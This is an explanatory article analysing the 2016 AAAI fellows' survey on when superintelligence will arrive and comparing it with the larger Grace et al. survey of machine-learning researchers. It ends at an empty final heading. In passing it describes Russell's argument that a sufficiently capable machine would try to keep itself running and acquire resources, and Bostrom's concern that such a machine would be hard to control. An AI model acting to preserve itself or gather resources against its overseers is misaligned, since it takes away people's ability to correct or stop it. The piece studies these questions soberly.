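# The 2016 survey of AAAI fellows on when superintelligence will arrive, and how it looks ten years later

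## What did the 2016 survey ask, and what did the fellows answer?

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society of AI researchers, sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its fellows. Its only question was when we will achieve superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human minds. Eighty fellows replied. None chose the next ten years, six chose ten to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose never. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who had asked AAAI to send the question, published the results on 20 September 2016 in *MIT Technology Review*, under the title "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

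### Who asked, and why

Etzioni was then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had set up and had picked him to run. He was also a professor at the University of Washington and a AAAI fellow himself. AAAI lists him as a member of a panel it convened in 2008 and 2009 to study the long-term future of AI, including the worry that people might lose control of intelligent machines.

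In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. He argued that a machine far more capable than people would be very hard to control. He also argued that it might follow soon after the first human-level machine, since a machine smarter than its designers could design an even smarter one, and so on (an "intelligence explosion"). By 2016 Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all publicly warned of the danger, and Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in Boston for research on keeping AI beneficial.

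Most of this alarm came from outside the field, and many researchers disliked it. In *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2016), a computer scientist at Duke University, traces the dislike to the field's history. Early researchers promised far more than they could deliver, funding dried up in the "AI winters" that followed, and the researchers who remained learned to avoid anything that seemed like hype. Conitzer also describes a talk that Bostrom gave at the 2016 AI conference in Phoenix. On the panel afterwards, Etzioni got a laugh by pointing out that the talk contained no data, but he immediately acknowledged that there could hardly be any on this subject.

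Etzioni ran the survey to supply data. Bostrom did have survey data, gathered with Vincent Müller, but many of the people in that sample specialised in building general intelligence and might be expected to think it close. Etzioni wanted to hear from the field's establishment. He also pointed to a contest, described in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016), in which the Allen Institute offered $50,000 for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science exam. About 8,000 teams competed, and none scored above 60%, even though the contest used only the multiple-choice questions.

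The survey went out the same month that Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. The known record gives only the month, so the fellows may have answered before, during or after the match. Etzioni was unmoved by AlphaGo's win and told Carmichael that superhuman play on a narrow task does not carry over to a broad range of tasks.

AAAI says it started the fellows programme in 1990 to recognise significant and sustained contributions, usually over at least ten years. Members nominate candidates, and a committee of nine existing fellows generally picks five to ten a year. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) names four fellows who answered Etzioni's survey: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Edward Feigenbaum, who helped found the study of expert systems; the roboticist Rodney Brooks; and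 Peter Norvig of Google.

However, the group lagged some years behind the research front. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who share with Hinton much of the credit for deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks, and the method behind AlphaGo), were not yet fellows when the question went out. AAAI elected them in 2020, and elected David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, in 2022.

### The question

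*Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), an entry in a catalogue of AI forecasts by the research group AI Impacts, records the survey's wording. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Among those fields it named social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. It then asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

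The survey credited this definition to Bostrom's 2014 book, but it appears word for word in Bostrom (1998), *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. The paper explains that the definition leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not intellects, and which do badly at much that one person does easily, such as holding a conversation. The 2014 book has a looser version, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The wording the fellows saw is slightly more demanding because it compares the machine with the best human brains rather than with people in general.

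The 1998 paper also made a case that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. A fellow who accepted that case in 2016 would have chosen one of the two earlier answers.

The fellows very likely ticked boxes, though AI Impacts allows that they might have typed in a number of years, which Etzioni then grouped. Walsh describes a choice of four answers, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who took part, reports his own reply in that form. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Dafoe, gives it as "more than 25 years".

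Some fellows added comments, and Etzioni printed a few without names. Brown's *A.I. Experts*, a news report from the week of publication, repeats three of them. One fellow wrote: "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." Another pointed to the millions of years of evolution behind the human brain, and added that programs can beat people at single-purpose tasks but that the world is not neatly divided into such tasks. The third criticised Bostrom himself, calling him a "professional scare monger" and the Donald Trump of AI. Etzioni apologised that November for printing the Trump comparison.

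The survey's sponsor picked out these three remarks, so they are no guide to what the 80 respondents thought, but they do show two things about the form. The fellow who expected superintelligence to take centuries had to choose the same answer as anyone who expected it in 2045, and according to Carmichael, many others would have chosen "several centuries" had the survey offered it. The question also opened with the name of a man who greatly irritated at least one respondent. The name may have affected some answers, but nobody tested a version without it.

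### The boxes as dates

Counting from March 2016, the period in the first box ended in March 2026, and the second ends in March 2041, when the third begins. Carmichael puts the poll in the summer of 2016, which would make both dates a few months later, but AI Impacts and Walsh agree on March. As of December 2026, the second period has a little over 14 years left. The third has no end date, and no one could ever confirm "never".

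| Answer | Dates it covers | Replies | Share of replies | 95% interval | Worst-case range, all 193 fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | to March 2026 | 0 | 0% | 0–4% | 0–59% |
| In the next 10–25 years | March 2026 to March 2041 | 6 | 7.5% | 3.5–15% | 3–62% |
| In more than 25 years | after March 2041 | 54 | 67.5% | 57–77% | 28–87% |
| Never | no date | 20 | 25% | 17–35% | 10–69% |

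The last two columns are calculations from the published counts, and they deal with separate problems.

### Sampling error

If the 80 fellows who replied were a random draw from a large population of similar researchers, a different draw would have given somewhat different counts. The 95% interval (here the Wilson interval, a standard formula that works well for small counts) is the range of population shares that would make the observed count unsurprising. For 6 out of 80, it runs from about 3.5% to 15%, so the true share who expected superintelligence between 2026 and 2041 could have been half the reported 7.5%, or double it.

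None of the 80 fellows who replied expected superintelligence within ten years, but some researchers in the wider profession may have. If a share *p* of the population expected it, the chance that 80 random replies would include nobody of that opinion is (1 − *p*)^80. That chance is 45% at *p* = 1% and falls to 5% at about *p* = 3.7%. The survey result is therefore compatible with a true share of up to about 3.7%, or one researcher in 27.

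The ranges are about a quarter narrower if they describe only the 193 fellows rather than a larger population, because four in ten of those fellows answered the survey. If five of the 193 held the ten-year view, the probability that none of them responded, by chance alone, would be about 7%. With six, it would be under 4%.

### The 113 who did not answer

The fellows who replied probably weren't a random sample, though all of this assumes they were. People answer surveys on subjects they care about. Walsh points to Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, where delegates to a conference on general intelligence had the highest response rate (64%, against 31% overall) and also tended to give earlier dates. Among the AAAI fellows, the bias could have gone in either direction. Fellows who were annoyed by the press coverage had a reason to answer, as did those who shared Bostrom's concern, while those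 who thought the question silly had a reason to ignore it.

Without assumptions about the 113 fellows who did not respond, the counts show only that between 3% and 62% of all 193 fellows expected superintelligence within 25 years. The low figure (6 of 193) applies if none of the 113 expected it, and the high figure (119 of 193) applies if all of them did.

The upper extreme is not believable, because it would require all the fellows who didn't respond to hold a view that only one in 13 respondents held. If they were three times as likely as the respondents to expect superintelligence by 2041, the overall share would still be only about 16%. For a majority of all fellows to have held that view, 91 of the 113 who didn't respond, or four in five, would have had to hold it. So the main result, that most fellows put superintelligence after 2041 or ruled it out, is fairly reliable. The 7.5% is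 a rough estimate for the fellows as a whole, and isn't accurate to a decimal place.

A 41% response rate is respectable for a poll of busy people, incidentally. The trouble is that nothing is known about the other 59%.

### Timelines, HLMI and aggregate forecasts

Researchers call a forecast of when AI will reach a given level a *timeline*. A careful timeline gives the probability that AI will have reached that level by each future year. Many surveys ask about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which in the largest of them means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Walsh, following Müller and Bostrom, used a weaker definition, under which a computer need only carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Superintelligence differs from both, because Bostrom's definition requires a machine to be "much smarter" than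 the best human brains. Machines that did every job slightly better and more cheaply than human workers would therefore count as HLMI but not as superintelligence. A machine that outthought every scientist would be superintelligent, but if it cost far more per hour than a human worker, it would not meet the stronger definition of HLMI.

An *aggregate forecast* combines the curves of many respondents into one, usually by averaging their probabilities for each year. If one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2041 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, even though neither researcher gave that estimate.

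Etzioni's survey did not ask fellows for probabilities over time, so it yields no aggregate forecast. The 7.5% is the share of fellows who ticked the second box, not the probability that superintelligence arrives by 2041, and the two can differ widely. Suppose each fellow ticked the box containing the date by which he or she thought superintelligence as likely as not. Suppose also that the six in the second box gave it a 60% chance of arriving by March 2041 and the 20 who said never gave it none. If the 54 in the third box each gave it a 5% chance, the average across all 80 fellows would be 8%. If they each gave it 45%, the average would be 35%, with the same survey answers. Walsh similarly complained that the question was ambiguous and the answers too coarse to support many conclusions. He thought the replies looked similar to Müller and Bostrom's if "when do you think" meant the date by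 which a respondent was 90% sure. The survey did not tell the fellows whether to give that date, an even-odds date or their best guess.

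## Did the answers show that experts saw no threat?

The answers did not show that experts saw no threat, because the fellows were predicting when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Most of those who replied expected it to take more than 25 years. Etzioni relied on two assumptions to draw a conclusion about danger from these predictions, and he did not ask the fellows about either.

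### The argument step by step

According to the article's subtitle, if you ask the people who should really know, "few believe AI is a threat to humanity". In full, the reasoning runs:

1. Of the fellows who replied, 92.5% said that superintelligence would take more than 25 years or would never come.
2. Anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon.
3. People who place a technology beyond the foreseeable horizon do not regard it as a threat.
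4. So few experts regard superintelligence as a threat.

The 92.5% figure comes from the fellows' answers, but it was Etzioni who called 25 years the foreseeable horizon. He did not ask the fellows how far ahead anyone can see. His conclusion that experts saw no threat also depends on an assumption he never stated, that people don't feel threatened by what they think is far off.

Some news outlets then reported the label as the fellows' own opinion. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reported that 92% of the respondents thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. Etzioni was imprecise about the survey too. In an interview that autumn, Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he defended the view that human-level AI is at least 25 years away by saying he had asked the fellows when a computer would be "as smart as people are in the broad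 sense". The survey had asked about superintelligence, which is a higher bar, and a fellow could easily have expected human-level AI before 2041 and superintelligence after it. He also left out the six fellows who had chosen ten to 25 years.

Nature World News' *Artificial Intelligence* (2016) quotes a narrower claim from the article, that the available data do not support predictions of superintelligence on the foreseeable horizon. That is a fair summary of the replies if the horizon is 25 years. Editors usually write headlines, so Etzioni may not be solely responsible for the headline's overreach. By November 2019, when AI Impacts looked the article up, it had a milder title, "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think". That title still reports an opinion about the threat, which the survey had not asked the fellows about.

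### The reply by Dafoe and Russell

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell answered in the same magazine on 2 November 2016. Their plainest point is that Etzioni asked nobody about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked, and Dafoe and Russell report that more than half of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or catastrophic outcome. (Only 29 people from that list took part, by Walsh's count, so "more than half" could mean 15 people.)

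Russell himself had ticked "more than 25 years". By Etzioni's reasoning, that answer was evidence that experts were unconcerned, yet Russell was one of Bostrom's most vocal supporters within AI. Bostrom would have counted as unconcerned too, because he had written that the median answers in his own surveys gave too little probability to late dates.

A reader might suspect that Russell was an exception. However, three other fellows who took part are on record, and their views on danger do not line up with their dates:

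- **Geoffrey Hinton** did not expect AI before 2070, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), but he placed himself "in the camp that is hopeless". He thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people, and he remarked that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.
- **Edward Feigenbaum** told the same magazine that AI was "eons away" and that it was ridiculous to discuss such dangers so early.
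- **Rodney Brooks** had a reason for calm that did not depend on dates. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), quotes him as arguing that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing people. Russell answers that it could understand them perfectly well and still have no reason to stop.

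The survey was anonymous, but Hinton and Feigenbaum probably gave the same answer. Of the two, only Feigenbaum reasoned the way Etzioni assumed experts do.

Dafoe and Russell also object that Bostrom never claimed superintelligence was close. He writes in his book that his argument does not depend on a breakthrough being near or on anyone being able to predict when it will come. The argument is about what happens if people build such a machine, so evidence that the machine is far off does not refute it. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky also warned of the risk, and as far as Dafoe and Russell knew, none of them called it imminent.

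They then offer a rival headline for the same figures, "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable." The arithmetic is right, since 60 of the 80 fellows chose an answer with a date. But "inevitable" is too strong, because a fellow can expect superintelligence after 2041 without thinking it is bound to happen. The headline works well as a parody, since it goes beyond the replies about as far as Etzioni's did.

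Their last major point is that a distant risk can still call for early work. They write that by Etzioni's logic, we should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. The comparison refutes a rule that anything more than 25 years away can be ignored, but it proves less about AI in particular, because by 2016 scientists had measured the warming and knew which emissions to cut, while nobody knew how a superintelligent machine would work.

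Dafoe and Russell also retell the story of Ernest Rutherford, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The story is a reason to doubt that experts can see 25 years ahead, but it is only one example, and AI researchers have a long record of predicting advances too early.

### Etzioni's response

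The magazine printed a short response from Etzioni under the reply. He listed three points of agreement. The first was that both sides should avoid personal attacks (Bostrom had accepted his apology for the Trump comparison). The second was that scientists should assess statements about AI risk using data, which he said his article had offered and nobody else had. The third was that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, though a new White House report on AI had eased that worry somewhat. He acknowledged that they still differed on many details, "but time will tell".

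He was right to want data, and right that these data were new. But he did not defend the 25-year horizon or explain how Russell's answer could be evidence of a lack of concern. Knowing when superintelligence arrives would not show what the fellows thought of the risk in March 2016.

Both sides could cite the White House report, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on AI risk, quotes in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The report described "a broad chasm" between existing AI and general AI, but it also recommended research on longer-term capabilities and on how to manage the challenges they would bring.

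### Threat and urgency

Etzioni thought superintelligence could be dangerous even if it arrived late. He told Scientific American that AI could absolutely spell doom for humanity over a thousand years, and he told Carmichael that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a scale of 50 or 100 years and more. He disputed the urgency. The New Yorker reports that he had written a brief paper on the philosophical questions decades earlier and had concluded that the problem was too remote to think about productively.

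Another survey, conducted within months of Etzioni's poll, had separate questions on threat and urgency. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports answers collected in May and June 2016 from researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey included an excerpt from Russell's argument about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. When asked about the problem he described, 70% said it was at least moderately important, and only 11% said it was not a real problem. But 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and about 8% thought it more valuable.

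The researchers mostly thought the problem was real but could wait. They were not AAAI fellows, and they had just read one side of the case, so their percentages can't be applied to the fellows. Still, their answers are much closer to what Etzioni wanted to know than anything in his own survey.

### When waiting makes sense

A late date can justify low concern, but only with a further assumption. Waiting is safe if preparation is quick, or if clear warning signs come early enough to leave time for it. Waiting is better than starting now if most of the work done now would be wasted.

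Russell uses the example of an asteroid to explain why preparation time matters. If astronomers found one on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work. If superintelligence arrives in year *T* and preparation takes *P* years, work has to start by *T* − *P*. For a fellow who expected it in 2066, work could wait until 2056 if preparation took ten years, but had to start in 2016 if it took 50. Bostrom worried that learning to control a superintelligent machine would take longer than learning to build one, in which case waiting is unsafe whatever the arrival date.

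In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the economist Robin Hanson makes a case for waiting for warning signs. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and his case depends mainly on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning whether it comes in a few big jumps or many small steps. Suppose the average forecast is 200 years. If progress is smooth, AI might arrive between 180 and 220 years from now, and there is no hurry. If AI depends on one breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance is 1 in 200 each year, or about 12% over 25 years. Two fellows with the same average forecast could therefore tick the same box but have very different reasons to worry.

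Hanson believed that most innovation comes in small steps, so people would see concrete problems before it was too late to fix them. (Etzioni later proposed some warning signs, and the 2020 forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists fully self-driving cars and AI doctors among them.) Bostrom answered in The New Yorker that even steady progress might raise no alarm. Researchers could work for decades to match a mouse, then a chimp, then a dull human, and find that the remaining step to genius was trivial.

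Some people who worked on existential risk granted that early research could be wasted. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), argues that we see the distant future less clearly, so specific research done decades ahead may tackle the wrong risk, or the right risk in the wrong way. He thought it quite plausible that such work had less than a tenth of the value it would have later. But work that recruits more people or corrects the direction of the whole effort could be worth ten times as much if done early, and research that must be done in many successive stages needs an early start.

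Hanson doubted even the value of recruiting people to work on the problem, which he compared to asking people in the year 1000 to build up a field to deal with nuclear war. He also feared that the public would come to see warnings about AI as scaremongering and ignore them once the problem became acute.

Much of this disagreement is about how far away superintelligence is. Ord was planning around median forecasts of 2040 to 2050, and Hanson around an arrival one to several centuries away. A fellow with Ord's reasons to start and one with Hanson's reasons to wait would probably have chosen the same survey answer.

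### What the critics left unanswered

Dafoe and Russell say almost nothing about the 20 fellows who answered "never". If those fellows were right, there is no superintelligence to prepare for, and the climate and asteroid comparisons don't apply. Russell did address the claim of impossibility in 2019, when he criticised a 2016 Stanford-based report, written by a panel that included Etzioni and Brooks, for calling superhuman robots probably impossible. He found no argument or evidence in the report and attributed the claim to tribalism, which is a guess about motive. But he also fairly asks what could show that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain.

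"Never" is hard to interpret. A fellow might have meant that superintelligence is impossible, that people will choose not to build it, or that civilisation will collapse first, which is not a reassuring prediction. The answer also doesn't rule out danger from machines that fall short of superintelligence.

The critics also do not answer the case for spending on nearer problems. Etzioni named jobs, weapons and discrimination in lending as the real issues, and worried that talk of the far future would distract from them. Showing that a distant risk deserves some early work does not establish how much work it deserves or what should be given up for it, and neither side offered a figure.

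The sums at stake were small, though. Musk's $10 million for safety research was less than 1% of what IBM alone had committed to its Watson system. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising AI's risks, even though most thought Russell's problem a less valuable one to work on. The small sums may help explain this apparent contradiction, since a researcher can rank a problem low and still think it gets too little money.

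## Did the larger 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues disagree with it?

The two surveys mostly agree. Two months after the fellows answered Etzioni's question, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and four co-authors asked a larger group of researchers about HLMI, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, the researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. Their average forecast implies a chance of just under 30% by 2041, 25 years after the survey, while only 7.5% of the fellows expected superintelligence by then. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is an average of probabilities and the second is a share of people. A researcher who gave HLMI a 30% chance by 2041 would have ticked "more than 25 years", as most of the fellows did.

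### Who answered

Grace and colleagues wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the top machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. To avoid hearing only from people with strong views, the team left the subject out of the invitation, kept the questionnaire to about 12 minutes and offered payment.

Each respondent received a random subset of the questions, so fewer than 352 people answered any one of them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a later repeat of the survey, lists 259 replies in 2016 for HLMI and 97 for the automation of all occupations.

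The team also looked up the public profiles of 399 authors who had not replied. These authors had spent longer in the field than the respondents (11.1 years on average, against 8.6) and had more citations (about 4,500, against 2,700). The differences probably had little effect on the survey's dates, because neither seniority nor citations predicted a respondent's forecast. AAAI fellows are much more senior than the typical conference author, and this result is some reason not to expect later dates from them because of their seniority. But it is weak evidence, because the median respondent had a career of only six years and few can have been as senior as a fellow.

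Grace's team were no more neutral than Etzioni. They thanked Bostrom for inspiring their work, and one of them, Allan Dafoe, co-wrote the reply to Etzioni. But they published their full questions and the median answers, so readers can check how they reached their headline figures.

### How three answers become one curve

Each respondent gave three points on a timeline, for example a 10% chance of HLMI within 15 years, 50% within 40 and 90% within 100. To get a forecast for every year, the team fitted a cumulative gamma curve to each respondent's points. This curve starts at zero, climbs and then levels off towards 100%. Its two parameters are a shape *k*, which controls how slowly it starts, and a scale *θ*, in years, which stretches it along the time axis. For each respondent, the team used the *k* and *θ* that minimised the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated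 probabilities.

They then averaged the curves. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is respondent *i*'s probability that HLMI arrives within *t* years, the aggregate forecast for *n* respondents is

*A*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

For HLMI, *A*(*t*) reached 10% at nine years (2025) and 50% at 45 years (2061).

The 10% figure is an average, and the typical respondent gave a lower chance. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the answers before any curve fitting. Among respondents asked for the chance of HLMI within ten years, the median answer was 1%. Among those asked when the chance would reach 10%, the median answer was 15 years. So most respondents thought HLMI by 2026 very unlikely, and a minority who thought it fairly likely pulled the average up.

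Scott Alexander, who disclosed that he was in a relationship with Grace, made this mistake in an otherwise sharp review on his blog Slate Star Codex. He wrote that half of the experts saw at least a 10% chance of such AI within ten years. He multiplied that half by the shares who accepted two other claims to estimate that 14% of experts thought AI might be soon, superintelligent and hostile. The median answers show that "half" was too high.

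The choice of curve had little effect on the aggregate forecast in the 2023 repeat of the survey. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't match all three of a respondent's answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that some of the fitted curves were barely affected by a respondent's 10% or 90% answer. When he refitted the data with curves that matched all three answers exactly, the aggregate hardly changed.

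The method of averaging makes more difference, mainly at the ends of the curve. Adamczewski found that taking the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year, instead of the mean, gave lower chances in the early years and higher ones later. The 50% date from the 2016 survey changes little, though. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the 2016 answers in *Forecasting AI Progress*, using the median shape and the median scale across respondents, and got 2058 instead of 2061.

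### How much the respondents disagreed with each other

Individual forecasts varied very widely around the average. Alexander pointed out that some of the curves in the paper were close to 100% by 2035, while others were at 20% or less in 2100. The respondents do not seem to have known how much they differed, since more than half said "not much" when asked how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI.

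The clearest pattern was geographical. On average, respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took theirs in North America. The gap was slightly larger between China (28 years) and the United States (76 years), the two countries with the most respondents. A first degree is only a rough guide to where someone comes from, and many of the Asian respondents had since moved abroad. Grace and colleagues did not explain the gap, but it was much too large to be sampling error.

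AAAI began as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and if its fellows were still mostly North American in 2016, their answers should be compared with the North American respondents' 74-year forecast. In that case, the fellows had even more reason to choose "more than 25 years" than the overall average suggests.

### Tasks against occupations

Grace and colleagues asked a separate group of respondents about the *full automation of labour*, the point at which machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The average forecast was a 10% chance of this within 20 years (by 2036) and a 50% chance within 122 years (by 2138).

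That is 77 years later than the date for HLMI, but it should be no later. Occupations are made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Both questions were about feasibility, so the time employers might take to adopt the machines should make no difference.

The gap was also large before any averaging. The median answer for the chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation, a thousandfold difference. The median answer for when the chance would reach 50% was 40 years for HLMI and 90 years for full automation.

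This looks like a *framing effect*, a change in the answer caused by the form of the question rather than its subject. But the two groups did not go through quite the same steps. Respondents who were asked about full automation had to say beforehand when machines would take over from truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to go. Even a few minutes' thought about surgeons might push anyone's dates back.

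In their 2024 report, Grace and colleagues added other possible causes. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. The team did not know which of these mattered.

Alexander suggested that people underestimate the difficulty of work they know only from outside, and one result fits this. The median respondent thought machines had an even chance of doing *every* task, presumably including AI research, in 40 years, but an even chance of replacing AI researchers in 50.

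If Alexander is right, the later dates deserve more weight, because respondents gave them after thinking about particular jobs. But detailed thought can also mislead, since a person who lists the obstacles to automating a job may forget that many people will be working on them at once. The survey shows that many researchers had no firm date in mind and that the order of the questions could move their answers by decades, but it doesn't show which date is better.

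Readers have mostly remembered the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Altmetric, a company that tracks public attention to research, ranked Grace and colleagues' paper 16th among the most discussed articles of 2017. Adamczewski later looked at papers that cited the 2023 repeat of the survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six of the seven gave only the HLMI date.

### Asking for a year against asking for a probability

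The team found another framing effect across the forecasting questions. They gave half the respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach each one. They gave the other half three periods and asked for the probability of HLMI within each.

These are two ways of asking for points on the same curve, so a consistent forecaster would give matching answers. The respondents didn't:

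| Form of the question | Median answers for HLMI |
|---|---|
| In how many years will the chance be 10%, 50% and 90%? | 15, 40 and 100 years |
| What is the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years? | 1%, 10% and 30% |

The median answer from the group asked for years implies a 50% chance within 40 years, while the median from the group asked for probabilities is 30%. The team assigned people to the two groups at random, so the form of the question probably caused the difference. In a statistical model that also allowed for region, seniority and other traits, respondents asked for years forecast dates about 30% sooner than those asked for probabilities.

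Nobody knows which form gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two. The gap may exist because people who are asked when the chance will reach 90% tend to accept that it will. Someone who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive can give a low number when asked for a probability, but has to think of a very distant year when asked for a date.

The paper's method section gives the three periods as 10, 25 and 50 years, but for HLMI the team used 10, 20 and 40. The 40 was a typing error. This makes the surveys harder to compare, because a question about 25 years would have matched the boundary between Etzioni's second and third boxes.

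### From HLMI to superintelligence

The fellows were predicting superintelligence, which is a higher bar than HLMI. Grace's team asked how likely machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would be to exist soon after HLMI. The median answer was 10% within two years and 50% within 30 years. The question counted machines that were vastly cheaper as well as those that were vastly more capable, so it set a lower bar than Bostrom's definition.

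The median respondent gave a 20% chance that machine intelligence would dramatically speed up overall technological progress, for instance tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would do so within 30 years. Respondents also read a short version of the argument for an intelligence explosion. Of these, 29% thought it was probably broadly correct, 21% thought the chances were about even, and half thought it was unlikely to be correct.

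Most of these researchers, then, did not expect vastly superior machines to follow human-level ones almost overnight, but they did not think it would take centuries either. An even chance of HLMI around 2060, followed by an even chance of much better machines within another 30 years, would put superintelligence in the last decade or so of this century. This estimate is crude because medians don't strictly add up, but it falls well within the fellows' third option, "more than 25 years".

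### Good and bad outcomes

Unlike Etzioni, Grace's team also asked about consequences. They told respondents to suppose that HLMI would exist and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median answers were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for neutral, 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. (They add up to only 80% because each is a separate median.)

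The typical respondent was therefore hopeful about HLMI, but still gave a 5% chance to a result as bad as extinction. Grace thought this was especially notable, but allowed that it could come from people's poor handling of small probabilities. A respondent who thinks such a result is unlikely but can't rule it out may well type 5% without meaning exactly that.

The respondents also read a short version of Russell's case for concern. A machine's goal may not match human values, which are very hard to specify. Any sufficiently capable machine will try to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help it achieve almost any goal. It may also push whatever its goal leaves out to extremes, so its owners, like King Midas, get exactly what they asked for and not what they wanted.

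Most respondents thought this was a real problem but not an urgent one. Only 5% placed it among the most important problems in the field. Respondents were divided on its difficulty, with 33% rating it harder than other problems in AI and 26% rating it easier.

These answers count against Etzioni's unstated assumption that people don't feel threatened by what they think is far off. As a group, the machine-learning researchers thought HLMI was decades away and still gave disaster some probability. They were told to assume that HLMI would arrive, though, so their 5% is not a forecast of disaster by any particular date.

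### Putting the forecasts into the fellows' boxes

To compare the surveys, one can work out which box a respondent in the Grace survey would have ticked on the fellows' form. The aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. A gamma curve takes five times as long to reach 50% as to reach 10% when its shape *k* is about 1.24. With that shape, it reaches 50% at 45 years if its scale *θ* is about 48 years.

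This curve gives HLMI an 11% chance of arriving within ten years and just under 30% within 25. That leaves about 19% for the period in Etzioni's second box, 10 to 25 years, and 70% for later dates. The true aggregate is an average of many gamma curves and may not be a gamma curve itself, but this hardly affects the result, since a straight line between the two published points gives 28% at 25 years.

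A respondent with this curve would choose "more than 25 years" on almost any reading of the question. The curve reaches 50% at 45 years, and most of its probability lies beyond 25 years. If, as Walsh suggests, "when do you think" meant the date by which a respondent was 90% sure, the median answer of 100 years is also more than 25 years. Only a respondent who took the question to mean "how soon could it happen?" would choose an earlier option.

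Dafoe and Russell had made a similar argument in their reply to Etzioni, using Müller and Bostrom's survey. More than half of the people in that survey thought it would take more than 25 years for the chance of human-level machines to reach 50%. Dafoe and Russell therefore found it unsurprising that most fellows put superintelligence, which is harder to achieve, more than 25 years away.

The table below assumes that people tick the box containing their even-odds date. The 1% in the last row belongs to an imaginary sceptic.

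| Forecast from 2016 | Even-odds date | Chance by 2041 | Box on the fellows' form |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, first degree in Asia | 2046 | below 50% | more than 25 years |
| HLMI, all respondents | 2061 | just under 30% | more than 25 years |
| HLMI, first degree in North America | 2090 | below 50% | more than 25 years |
| Full automation of labour | 2138 | about 12% | more than 25 years |
| HLMI, imaginary sceptic | centuries away | 1% | more than 25 years |

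All the large disagreements that Grace and colleagues found fall within a single box on the fellows' form, including the 44-year gap between Asian and North American respondents and the 77-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. The differences matter because a government that believed the first row would have good reason to start preparing at once, while one that believed the last could reasonably leave preparation to its successors.

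### How far the surveys agree

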